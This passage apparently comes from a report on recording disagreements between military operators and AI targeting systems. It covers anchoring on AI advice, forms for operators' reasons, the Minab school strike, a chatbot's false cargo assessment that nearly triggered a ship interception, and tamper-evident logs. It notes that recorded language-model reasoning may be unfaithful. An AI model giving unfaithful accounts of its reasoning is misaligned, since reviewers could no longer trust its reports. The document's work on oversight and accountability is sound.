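Seck argues that records should instead emphasize the system's reasoning, because institutions often have a legal duty to explain a decision by citing specific factors, and a record of test results does not do that. His software records its reasoning at every step. He tested it on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to pay for treatment, and it decided 10 correctly. The two systems he compared it with each made five or six wrong decisions without flagging them for human review. The test was very small, and it measured whether the decisions were right and whether errors reached a reviewer, not whether the recorded reasoning matched how the software reached its decisions. Recording the reasoning at the time ensures that nobody made it up later, but a language model writes much of it, so it could still be unfaithful.

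Caputo also accepts part of the case for explanations. He argues that people cannot meaningfully review or contest government action they don't understand, and that outsiders need to understand the reasons and trade-offs behind a specific decision. A test result covers a whole class of contacts, so it cannot show whether the system was wrong about this boat. Tests may also have missed the relevant conditions. If the evaluators always used fresh images, their error rate does not measure how the system performs on a picture that is 110 seconds old, although the saved inputs would reveal the problem.

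Tests and inputs help least when the disagreement is about priorities. In the earlier ambulance dispute, the system and the dispatcher agreed about the patient but disagreed about whether to keep the last ambulance in the district free, which no error rate can settle. The dispatcher needs to know whether the system took into account that the district would have no ambulance left. A stated reason is the quickest way to find out, provided that someone later checks it by changing the number of ambulances and running the system again.

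In most disagreements over what an object is, inputs and test results are better evidence of why the system produced its output than its stated reasons are, and a command that can keep only one kind of record should choose them. The stated reasons are still worth keeping, because they take up only a few kilobytes and are the best evidence of what the system told the operator. How much weight they should carry against anyone in a legal proceeding is a separate matter.

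## Recording the operator's judgement and reasons

The operator rated contact A 0.15 for "attack craft" after seeing the system's 0.70, so the record does not show what rating the operator would have given independently. To learn that, a command has to ask the operator before showing the system's rating, which takes time and may affect the decision. It then has to collect the operator's reasons and treat them as cautiously as the system's, because people also give plausible reasons that do not reflect how they reached their judgement.

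### Asking before or after

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) treats anchoring to AI output as a result of limited time and effort. People start from the system's answer, adjust away from it, and stop too soon.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the effect in pathology, where experts made estimates alone and then again with AI advice. In a statistical model of 560 cases, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 in the final estimate, and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Anchoring occurred whether the advice was better or worse than the first estimate, and it was stronger under time stress. Suppose an operator who would have rated contact A at 0.15 alone instead combined the two views with these weights. Ignoring the model's constant term, the recorded rating would be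 0.55 × 0.15 + 0.44 × 0.70, or about 0.39. If the increase were subtracted from the operator's rating for "fishing boat", the distance from the system's ratings would fall from 0.55 to 0.31, barely enough to open a record.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared veterinary radiologists who saw an AI's output with the image to those who had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. The eleven in the first group and eight in the second looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71 per cent of the time and the second 65 per cent. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. Anchoring may therefore be weaker when the stakes are obvious, but 19 people are too few to settle this.

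Much of the influence seems to have come from the flag itself, which appeared when the AI's confidence reached 60 per cent. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 20 per cent of the findings just below that threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it. For those who answered before seeing it, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. A screen that changes from "send drone" to "recommend armed intercept" at a confidence of 0.60 might influence an operator in the same way.

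Asking people for their own answer before they see an AI's advice can also reduce agreement with wrong advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people tried to cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. When it picked the wrong ingredient to replace, people who saw its suggestion at once agreed 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent across three designs that made people answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. People with no AI still did much better on these questions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three such measures did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

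The extra time needed to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation varies. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant difference in time between their groups. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles about medicines for sick aliens, with a recommended limit of 60 seconds for each. People who saw the AI's recommendation at once took 39 seconds on average, and those who answered first took 56. When the AI's answer was wrong or second-best, the first group matched it 56 per cent of the time and the second group 42 per cent. The two groups had similar accuracy. An extra 17 seconds is less than 2 per cent of the 20 minutes available for contact A, but more than a third of the time if the operator has only 45 seconds.

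People can also be reluctant to change a first answer. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, or 5 per cent of the cases in which they had disagreed with its flags, although the AI was more accurate than they were. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found similar resistance across ten datasets. People switched in only 34 per cent of cases where their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and they kept their answer in 80 per cent of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

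Berger and colleagues propose asking a second person, who has seen no AI advice, to break the tie. On the existing data, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those gaps held elsewhere, the method would be more accurate than giving advice only if the AI was right more than about 53 per cent of the time. Officials say Maven's accuracy can be well below that in some conditions.

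People also misjudge how much the AI's view adds to their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. If an operator and a classifier both use the same camera still, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The record should therefore name the evidence the operator used.

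Recording the operator's judgement before showing the AI's output preserves that judgement for reviewers, even if it doesn't improve decisions. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. An operator who sees "0.95" may hardly look at the camera, so a rating taken afterwards would record a view the operator had barely formed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a protocol that hides the AI's output until the professional has entered an estimate, the main evidence and a confidence level. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or reinforces a wrong first guess.

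None of these experiments took place in an operations room. The closest are the aircraft identification task that Kahn and colleagues gave to cadets and a similar one that Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants in both answered before they received advice, so neither experiment compares answering before advice with answering after it. Based on the evidence from other fields, a command should ask for the operator's judgement before showing the AI's advice when there is time, and keep any later rating as well.

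### Ways of collecting reasons

A pick list is the quickest way to collect a reason, and software can count the entries, but the list offers only the reasons its designers thought of. Free text can hold a detail such as "nets on deck", but the operator has to look away from the contact to type it. Speech keeps the operator's hands and eyes free and preserves hesitation, but it is harder to search than text, and transcription software may garble it in a noisy room. A later interview can produce the fullest account, but by then the operator may have forgotten details or learned the outcome.

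Hospitals offer the best evidence on the first two methods. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses, and often asks for a reason when they override a warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent. Reviewers who checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' records judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of them appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert.

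Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, of which doctors overrode 95.2 per cent. The software required doctors to pick a reason from a list and then offered a free-text box.

| Recorded reason | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.4% |
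| "No overridden reason selected" | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
| "Physician clinical judgement" | 5.5% |
| Free text | 0.3% |
| All other options | 5.4% |

The two most common entries, which covered 81 per cent of overrides, contained no reason. Of the free text, 68 per cent was nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Only about one override in a thousand had a readable explanation, and some of those were phrases like "allowed by doctor".

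Yet two pharmacists who assessed 307 of the overrides judged 79 per cent appropriate, which shows that an empty reason is poor evidence of a bad decision. Because the sample took similar numbers from most types of alert, 79 per cent is not the rate for all 4.2 million overrides. The rate was 95 per cent for egg allergy alerts and only 43 per cent for newly recorded drug allergies. The pharmacists could tell which overrides were appropriate because the patients' records contained the facts that the doctors had not typed.

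A more specific list of reasons does not solve the problem. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care, and reviewers judged 32 per cent of them inappropriate. The most common reason, at 43.9 per cent, was "will monitor as recommended", which a reviewer can at least check against later tests. Doctors chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation in only 18 of those cases.

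### What carries over to a command post

The hospital override rates do not apply to command settings. Many hospital alerts are repetitive, and the software at the Saudi hospitals produced more than three alerts for every inpatient drug order. A doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make up one dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, could set off several "duplicate drug" alerts. Operators in a command that opens five disagreement records in a twelve-hour watch have far fewer to deal with. A commander also cannot take back a strike, whereas a doctor can monitor a patient after an override.

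Operators will probably treat the form much as doctors do. When a form interrupts their work, many people choose whichever entry closes it fastest, and an operator with a contact approaching has more reason to do so than a doctor at a desk. A command's pick list should therefore leave out entries such as "operator judgement" and name evidence instead, for example "live camera", "movement", "radio" or "local knowledge". It also needs a "no time to say" entry, or operators will pick a false reason to close the form.

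Reviewers in a command may also have less other evidence than the Saudi pharmacists had. A patient's record usually exists whatever the doctor types, but a boat that leaves the area may never be inspected. Saving the camera feed and the operator's screen will often help a reviewer more than a longer list of reasons.

### Why later accounts go wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave position as the reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

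In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other one. People noticed the switch in at most about a quarter of cases. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the face they had rejected had.

Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their earlier judgements. In 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various results of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow were. When later asked to recall their estimates, the same people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

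The same problem arose in a warship's operations room during the 1991 Gulf War. Michael Riley, an air defence officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, ordered the ship to fire at a radar contact that could have been an American aircraft but turned out to be an Iraqi missile. Riley believed he had seen it accelerate, but the psychologist Gary Klein reports in *Sources of Power* (1998) that the radar recording showed no such acceleration. Klein's team thought Riley had more likely responded, without knowing it, to the missile's low altitude, which made it appear on radar further from the coast than an aircraft would.

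Recording reasons promptly helps with forgetting and hindsight, but not with this last problem. Nisbett and Wilson questioned their shoppers straight after the choice, and the reasons they gave were still wrong. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report what they are attending to much more reliably than they can explain its causes. "What are you looking at?" is therefore a better question for an operator than "Why do you think that?"

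The critical decision method, which Klein and two colleagues described in 1989, puts this advice into practice. An interviewer takes an expert through one difficult incident several times:

1. The expert tells the story without interruption.
2. The two build a timeline and mark the points where the expert's view of the situation changed.
3. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw and heard, what they expected next, and which other options they considered.
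4. The interviewer asks what a novice might have missed, and what would have led the expert to decide differently.

For contact A, the interviewer could build the timeline from the log, so the operator would not have to remember when the system's rating appeared. The interview should come before any group review, because colleagues' accounts might mix with the operator's own.

The method can recover cues that nobody would mention on a form, but it still relies on memory, and a careless interviewer can suggest the answers. It can also take a couple of hours. A command should reserve it for the few disagreements that matter most, store each result as a separate entry, and check it against the recordings, as Klein's team did with Riley's account.

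### How recording affects operators

A disagreement creates work when the operator has the least time for it. The operator on contact A had to watch the camera, warn the commander and fill in a record about the same boat. Before the commander decides, the operator should have to record only what cannot wait.

Operators also write with future readers in mind. Six of the 18 free-text explanations in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* were that another healthcare provider had recommended the drug. This may have been true and relevant, but it also shifts responsibility to that provider. In command settings, "commander informed" may become the standard entry for the same reason. Keeping operators' statements out of disciplinary proceedings would reduce the temptation to shift responsibility.

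Requiring a reason only for overrides also makes agreeing less work than disagreeing. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can already reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and a form that appears only after an override adds to that incentive. It is unclear how many overrides such forms prevent. The Saudi doctors overrode nearly everything, but they needed only a click to give a reason, so their behaviour is little guide to how operators would respond to a three-minute form.

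Asking for a reason on one agreement in fifty, chosen at random, as suggested earlier, does little to correct this incentive. If a reason takes 20 seconds to give, an override adds 20 seconds of work, while an acceptance adds an average of 0.4 seconds. Asking for a reason on every acceptance would remove the difference, but on a watch with 100 contacts, operators would again write boilerplate.

A better arrangement is to have every operator give a first rating and name the main evidence on contacts where the action could be serious, whether or not they turn out to agree with the system. Disagreeing then takes almost no extra work at the console. On routine contacts, the random sample of acceptances is enough. The software should tell operators that an acceptance has been sampled only after they have accepted, since operators who know in advance will take more care than usual.

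### A procedure for contact A

The timing of the software's request for a first rating must not reveal the system's recommendation. If the software requests a rating only when the system has recommended an armed intercept, the operator can infer the recommendation from the request. The command could instead have the software request a rating for every contact on course to reach the harbour within half an hour.

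The operator does not have to rate every category at once, because a single answer can set off both triggers. The total variation distance is at least as large as the difference in any one category. If the operator taps "fishing boat, 80 per cent" and the system's figure is 25 per cent, the distance must be at least 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.30. The operator's probability for an attack craft can also be no higher than 0.20, which is below the cut-off of 0.60 for an armed intercept.

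With these rules, the morning might have gone as follows. The times are invented.

| Time | Event | Extra work for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 05:41:12 | The screen shows the track and live camera, hides the system's label, and asks what the contact is | None |
| 05:41:20 | The operator taps "fishing boat, 80 per cent" and "live camera" | 8 seconds |
| 05:41:21 | The label and recommendation appear, and the software opens a record | None |
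| 05:41:35 | The operator taps "no change" | 2 seconds |
| 05:42:20 | The operator tells the commander about the nets and the market, and the software saves the audio | None |
| 05:43:05 | The commander sends the drone | None |
| 05:47:00 | A colleague takes over the console while the operator completes the record | 3 minutes |
| 05:52:00 | The drone identifies a fishing boat | None |

The procedure adds about ten seconds before the decision. The only reason the operator gives aloud is the warning the commander needed anyway. The screen may hide the system's assessment of the contact, but never the contact itself, and the operator must be able to reveal the assessment at any time. If the contact could arrive within two minutes, the software should show everything immediately and record that the operator gave the rating after the system's output appeared.

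At 05:47 the operator fills in the remaining categories and answers two questions: what they could see or knew that the system might not have had, and what would have changed their mind. The software shows the saved screen as a reminder and stores the answers as a new entry. The operator finishes before the drone reaches the boat, but an entry completed after the outcome must be marked as such.

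## Passing disagreements up the chain of command and back into the data

A disagreement record helps during an operation only if it reaches the decision-maker before they decide. Somebody must also use it to correct the data, or the system will repeat its mistake. With contact A, the operator told the commander about the nets 45 seconds before the commander sent the drone. Two American cases from 2026 went much worse. In one, an analyst's doubt seems never to have reached the targeting database. In the other, a chatbot's error quickly reached commanders, who did not know it came from a chatbot.

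### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. Counts of the dead differ. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites the local prosecutor's total of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 156 dead in all, and the same figures for pupils and teachers, from interviews by Drop Site News. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iran's state broadcaster puts the total at 168 in PressTV's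 *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).

Some of the facts do not depend on anonymous sources. Commercial satellite images show that the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the neighbouring military base, apparently by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the target was military.

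The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested Iran had done it, and in July he said nobody might ever be able to say what happened. The Pentagon says the incident is still under investigation.

### What unnamed officials say went wrong

Most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. An earlier Bloomberg story, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, describes the first failure. In 2019 an analyst studying possible future targets noticed changes at a site the US had listed as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The analyst entered a remark in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official database the US uses to develop targets, and the information never reached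 commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

It is unclear how strong the analyst's warning was. Bloomberg's sources describe a remark about changes at the site. The New York Times earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. A reader could reasonably file a note about a new wall without acting on it, but not a note that the target was a school.

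The analyst disagreed with a database entry, and nobody has reported that an AI system had assessed the site by then. Seven years later, according to the officials, the same entry went into Maven with the site's old classification, and the software recommended the site as a target for the first day. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

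The officials also say that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. The New Indian Express's summary of the case notes that reviewers at every stage reportedly had high confidence in the military classification, and that the available reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school by itself. The triggers described earlier, which compare the operator's judgment with the system's output, would probably have opened no record in February 2026 because both rested on the same outdated entry. The only known disagreement was in a tool that the planners' database could not reach.

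Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said there was no evidence that it was, and that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them. A command can test for this misunderstanding by including a target with a known outdated entry in an exercise and seeing who, if anyone, raises the problem.

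Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on former officers and people familiar with the campaign to argue that intelligence staff had missed the school or failed to add it to the database. This fits the later accounts of overreliance on Maven, because people made the original error and the software then made it easier to miss. Albergotti's claim that AI would be unlikely to make such an error is weaker. An AI system that compared old and new images might well have caught the change, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

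Other checks could also have caught the error. Officials say that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody on it reviewed the site. Doctrine also gives commanders the option of target vetting, in which officials review any new imagery and disagreements about what a target is. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it is unclear whether Central Command began vetting before the war. If it did, officials would have had to find the 2019 remark before they could discuss it.

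### Changes since the strike

The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

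However, Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. The main one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule. When Maven flags an inconsistency, someone has to enter the correction in MIDB as well, or the warning could end up like the analyst's remark.

The inquiry's findings remain unpublished. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold them at least until after the elections. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. This deadline is weak because it depends on when the inquiry is considered complete, and the Pentagon calls it ongoing although officials say it has been all but complete for months. On 22 November, the Russian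 regional news site 72news.ru reported in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) that the causes of the strike had still not been announced, and put the dead at more than 170.

### The Chinese ship

The aborted interdiction three senators asked about in their letter appears to be one that CNN described in September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. The story is therefore less certain than its detail makes it seem.

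Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) relays an account from CNN's sources. In the spring, a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated among military officials.

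Four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and stopped. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The published accounts also do not explain why the officials looked again, the detail other commands could learn most from.

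The second use of AI probably did more harm than it seems. Many readers would check a chatbot's answer if they saw it in a chat window. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, observes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The formatting may not have changed the content, but it removed readers' main reason to doubt it.

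This could easily happen again. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, officials say that different parts of the military and the intelligence community use different tools under inconsistent instructions, and that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before an operation. One of CNN's sources said the ship incident was not the only such case. Veteran intelligence officials also said the technology pressures analysts to publish faster.

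### Labels that survive copying

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's standard disclosure for AI-generated products is one kind of provenance label. Airwars quotes the agency's then director, Vice Admiral Whitworth, as saying that it wanted to use AI "for everything, not just targeting". If the agency succeeds, almost everything it produces will carry the label, and readers will learn very little from the words "AI-generated" alone.

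The label should therefore state what the software did. In the ship case, AI identified the cargo and later arranged the text, and "AI-generated" would be true of both. A commander needs to know that software identified the cargo, but not that it chose the headings. A better label would read, "Cargo identified by a chatbot from the manifest and intercepts. No analyst has checked this against the originals."

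A label at the top of a document is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a briefing. It is safer to label each important claim, both with an identifier that software can trace to the source and in the wording of the claim. The identifier is lost when an officer reads the claim aloud, but the warning has a fair chance of surviving if the sentence begins "A chatbot assessed that".

Summaries are harder to handle because a language model that condenses ten pages into one may keep a claim and leave out its caveat. The surrounding software can prevent this by giving every summary the labels of all its source documents, but a summary of 40 documents then has 40 labels, and readers will stop looking at them. Matching each sentence to its own sources gives fewer labels, but the matches can be wrong. A command could use automatic matching for general reading and require a person to open the original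 source of any claim that would justify an armed action.

Labels also need to show when several reports have the same origin. Suppose the false report had gone into a shared database, and two other headquarters had repeated its finding. A commander would have seen three reports of nuclear components and might have thought they confirmed each other. The PROV format described earlier can link all three to one chatbot answer, so software could label them as having a single origin.

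The most important rule is that a command should treat a claim without a traceable source as unverified. Its software should not let anyone attach such a claim to an order for an armed action until a named person has checked it. Readers tend to assume that an unlabelled report is a person's work, so without this rule the reports with the worst record-keeping get the most trust. Secrecy does not justify an exception, because a label can show that a chatbot drew the conclusion without revealing whose messages were intercepted.

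### Who is told, and what has to wait

A disagreement should go to the person with authority over the action, who alone can stop it, and to whoever maintains the disputed data, who alone can correct the error. In 2019 no commander was about to attack Minab, so there was no one with that authority to alert. The warning had to stay with the database entry until somebody put the site on a target list, perhaps years later, and then be shown to that person.

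The time limit depends on how long the check takes and how long the action takes. Contact A could reach the harbour in 20 minutes. The drone needed about 9 minutes to identify it, and suppose the intercept crew would need 6 minutes to reach it:

$$20 - 9 - 6 = 5 \text{ minutes}$$

If the operator's doubt reaches the commander within 5 minutes, the commander has time to look first and still intercept. After that, the commander has to choose between looking and intercepting. The operator reported the doubt in just over one minute.

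An unresolved disagreement should block only the step that is hard to reverse. In the ship case, aircraft could take off and crews prepare while an analyst checked the manifest, as long as nobody boarded. The software should enforce the block, because many people in a hurry will click past a warning.

Waiting can be more dangerous than acting. An air defence crew that holds fire on an incoming missile may die, and a patient may die if a dispatcher holds back an ambulance. In these settings the commander or dispatcher must be able to lift the block at once. The software should record their name and the time, and prompt them for the reason later.

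The table applies the procedure to contact A and to a fixed site like the one in Minab. The time limits are invented.

| | Contact A | Fixed site on a target list |
|---|---|---|
| Who is alerted | The watch commander and the team that runs the camera feed | The database's owner, and every planner who later lists the site |
| Time limit | 5 minutes | 2 days for the owner to reply; at once when a planner lists the site |
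| What waits | The armed intercept | Any strike on the site |
| What can go ahead | The drone, with the crew on standby | New imagery and work on other targets |
| Who closes it | The commander decides the action; a reviewer later settles what the boat was | A second analyst, using evidence newer than the remark |
| What is corrected | The boat's label, and the delay in the classifier's images | The entry in the main database and every list copied from it |

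### Closing a disagreement and correcting the data

The commander's decision settles what to do, but not who was right. The record should track the two separately, because software that marks the whole disagreement "closed" after the decision will hide the question developers still need answered.

The person who closes the factual question should not be the person who wrote the disputed entry, and should have to answer the remark itself. The later reviews of the Minab building show why, since targeting staff were using seven-year-old imagery, according to the New York Times. Someone who rechecks an old image will probably reach the same conclusion, and the entry will then have a recent review date but no recent evidence. A database should therefore show the date of the newest image next to the date of the last review, and a disagreement should stay open if the review used no new evidence.

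Any analyst who doubts a site's classification should be able to attach a warning to its database entry immediately, but changing the classification should require independent confirmation. If one person could reclassify a site alone, a mistake could remove a real threat from the list, and an enemy could protect a barracks by marking it as a school on a public map. The warning alone would have been enough to make the planners look at Minab again.

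Not every remark about a building should block a strike. When an analyst types a remark, the software could prompt them to mark whether it could change what the site is identified as. If so, the software opens a disagreement, and otherwise it saves a note. The analyst's answer would also have shown how serious the 2019 remark was meant to be.

Once somebody has confirmed a correction, it has to go into the authoritative database and from there into every copy. Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, staff should not rely on local databases, but planners who have exported a list already have a local copy. The database's owner should notify everyone who has copied the old entry, require them to acknowledge the notice, and then search the current target lists to confirm that the entry has changed. The old classification should remain visible as history so a reviewer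 can see what planners believed on a given day.

False reports need the same treatment. Stopping the boarding did not remove the report on the Chinese ship from the systems that had received it. If a copy remains, another chatbot may later retrieve it as evidence about the same ship. The report's owner should mark every copy as withdrawn, give the reason, and prevent AI systems from retrieving it.

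### The cost in speed and attention

All these checks take time, and on 28 February planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, of which 10 are wrongly classified. Software that checks the list catches 8 of the 10 but also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 990, so only about one in 13 of its 107 flags is a real error. If each flag takes half an hour to check, checking them all takes 53.5 hours. Ten people could finish in under six hours, but Central Command's civilian harm team had only one person left, who would need about four and a half twelve-hour shifts.

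A stricter setting might produce only 20 false flags but catch 5 of the 10 errors. Review time would fall to 12.5 hours, and five misclassified sites would stay on the list. Neither setting is clearly right, but reviewers who find no error behind 12 of 13 flags will be tempted to dismiss the next one unread, much as the Saudi doctors overrode most of their alerts. Ranking the flags by consequence helps, so that reviewers check a possible school or hospital before a disputed building number.

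Holding back strikes on all 107 targets would also be a military disadvantage. Most of the targets would be legitimate, and some might be missile batteries that would fire before a reviewer had finished examining the photographs. A commander could reasonably strike a flagged battery on other evidence and leave a flagged office building for the second day.

Most of this conflict between speed and care is avoidable for fixed sites, because analysts can check them long before a war. The school had been visible in satellite images for years. But keeping a database current takes a lot of work. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American intelligence staff took more than a year to update several thousand outdated targets there.

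## Keeping the record intact and able to be replayed

When a command corrects a database entry, it keeps the old classification as history. A reviewer can rely on that history only if nobody could have changed it without leaving a trace. Disagreement records need the same protection because, after a bad outcome, several people may want to change what they wrote. The command must also be able to find the record years later and rerun the software on the saved inputs.

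### Hashes and chains

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect a later change or deletion, though it does not prevent one. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash.

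Suppose the log for contact A has four entries: the system's interpretation, the operator's rating, the operator's warning to the commander, and the decision to send the drone. Hashing each entry separately would not protect the warning, because someone could delete it together with its hash. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described a way to link entries in a chain, in which each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

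$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, and the double bar means the two are joined end to end. If someone deletes the warning, the hash stored with the decision no longer matches. To hide the deletion, they would have to recalculate every later hash, and the last one would then differ from any copy someone else had kept.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

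To confirm that one entry belongs to a long chain, a reviewer may need every later entry as well. For a chain of 1,048,576 entries at 2 kB each, that could be 2 GB of data, much of it secret and irrelevant to the case.

A Merkle tree avoids this. Ralph Merkle described the structure in *A Digital Signature Based on a Conventional Encryption Function* (1987). For the four entries on contact A, the software builds it as follows:

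1. It hashes each entry, giving *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It hashes *a* and *b* together, giving *ab*, and *c* and *d* together, giving *cd*.
3. It hashes *ab* and *cd* together, giving a single hash called the root.

To prove that the warning is in the log without revealing the other three entries, the command gives an inspector the warning and the hashes *d* and *ab*. The inspector hashes the warning to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *cd*, and combines *ab* with *cd* to get the root. If this matches the root that the inspector already holds, the warning was in the log when the command calculated that root.

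This proof of inclusion needs two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 1,048,576 is $2^{20}$, a log of that size needs 20:

$$20 \times 32 = 640 \text{ bytes}$$

The best-known standard built on such trees is Certificate Transparency, which governs public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 6962 in 2013 and revised it as RFC 9162 in 2021. The standard also defines a consistency proof, which shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. This proof is about as short as a proof of inclusion.

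### Checkpoints held by somebody else

The proofs are useful only if the inspector has a root that the command cannot replace. In Certificate Transparency, the log's operator signs a statement of the number of entries, the time and the root. A command could send such a signed checkpoint every minute to an inspector general or an allied headquarters. At about 200 bytes each, a day's checkpoints would total 288 kB and reveal nothing about any contact beyond how busy the log was.

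If the command later rewrote an entry, the new root would not match the one in the checkpoint. The command could not claim that the inspector had invented the old root, because the command had signed it. Anyone able to write to the log could still change entries made since the last checkpoint, and a longer interval between checkpoints gives them more time to do so.

A dishonest command could also keep two versions of the log and send each recipient a different root. The recipients can detect this only by comparing the roots they received. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach argued in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that such logs need frequent auditing, because tampering goes unnoticed unless someone checks for it.

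### What hashes cannot detect

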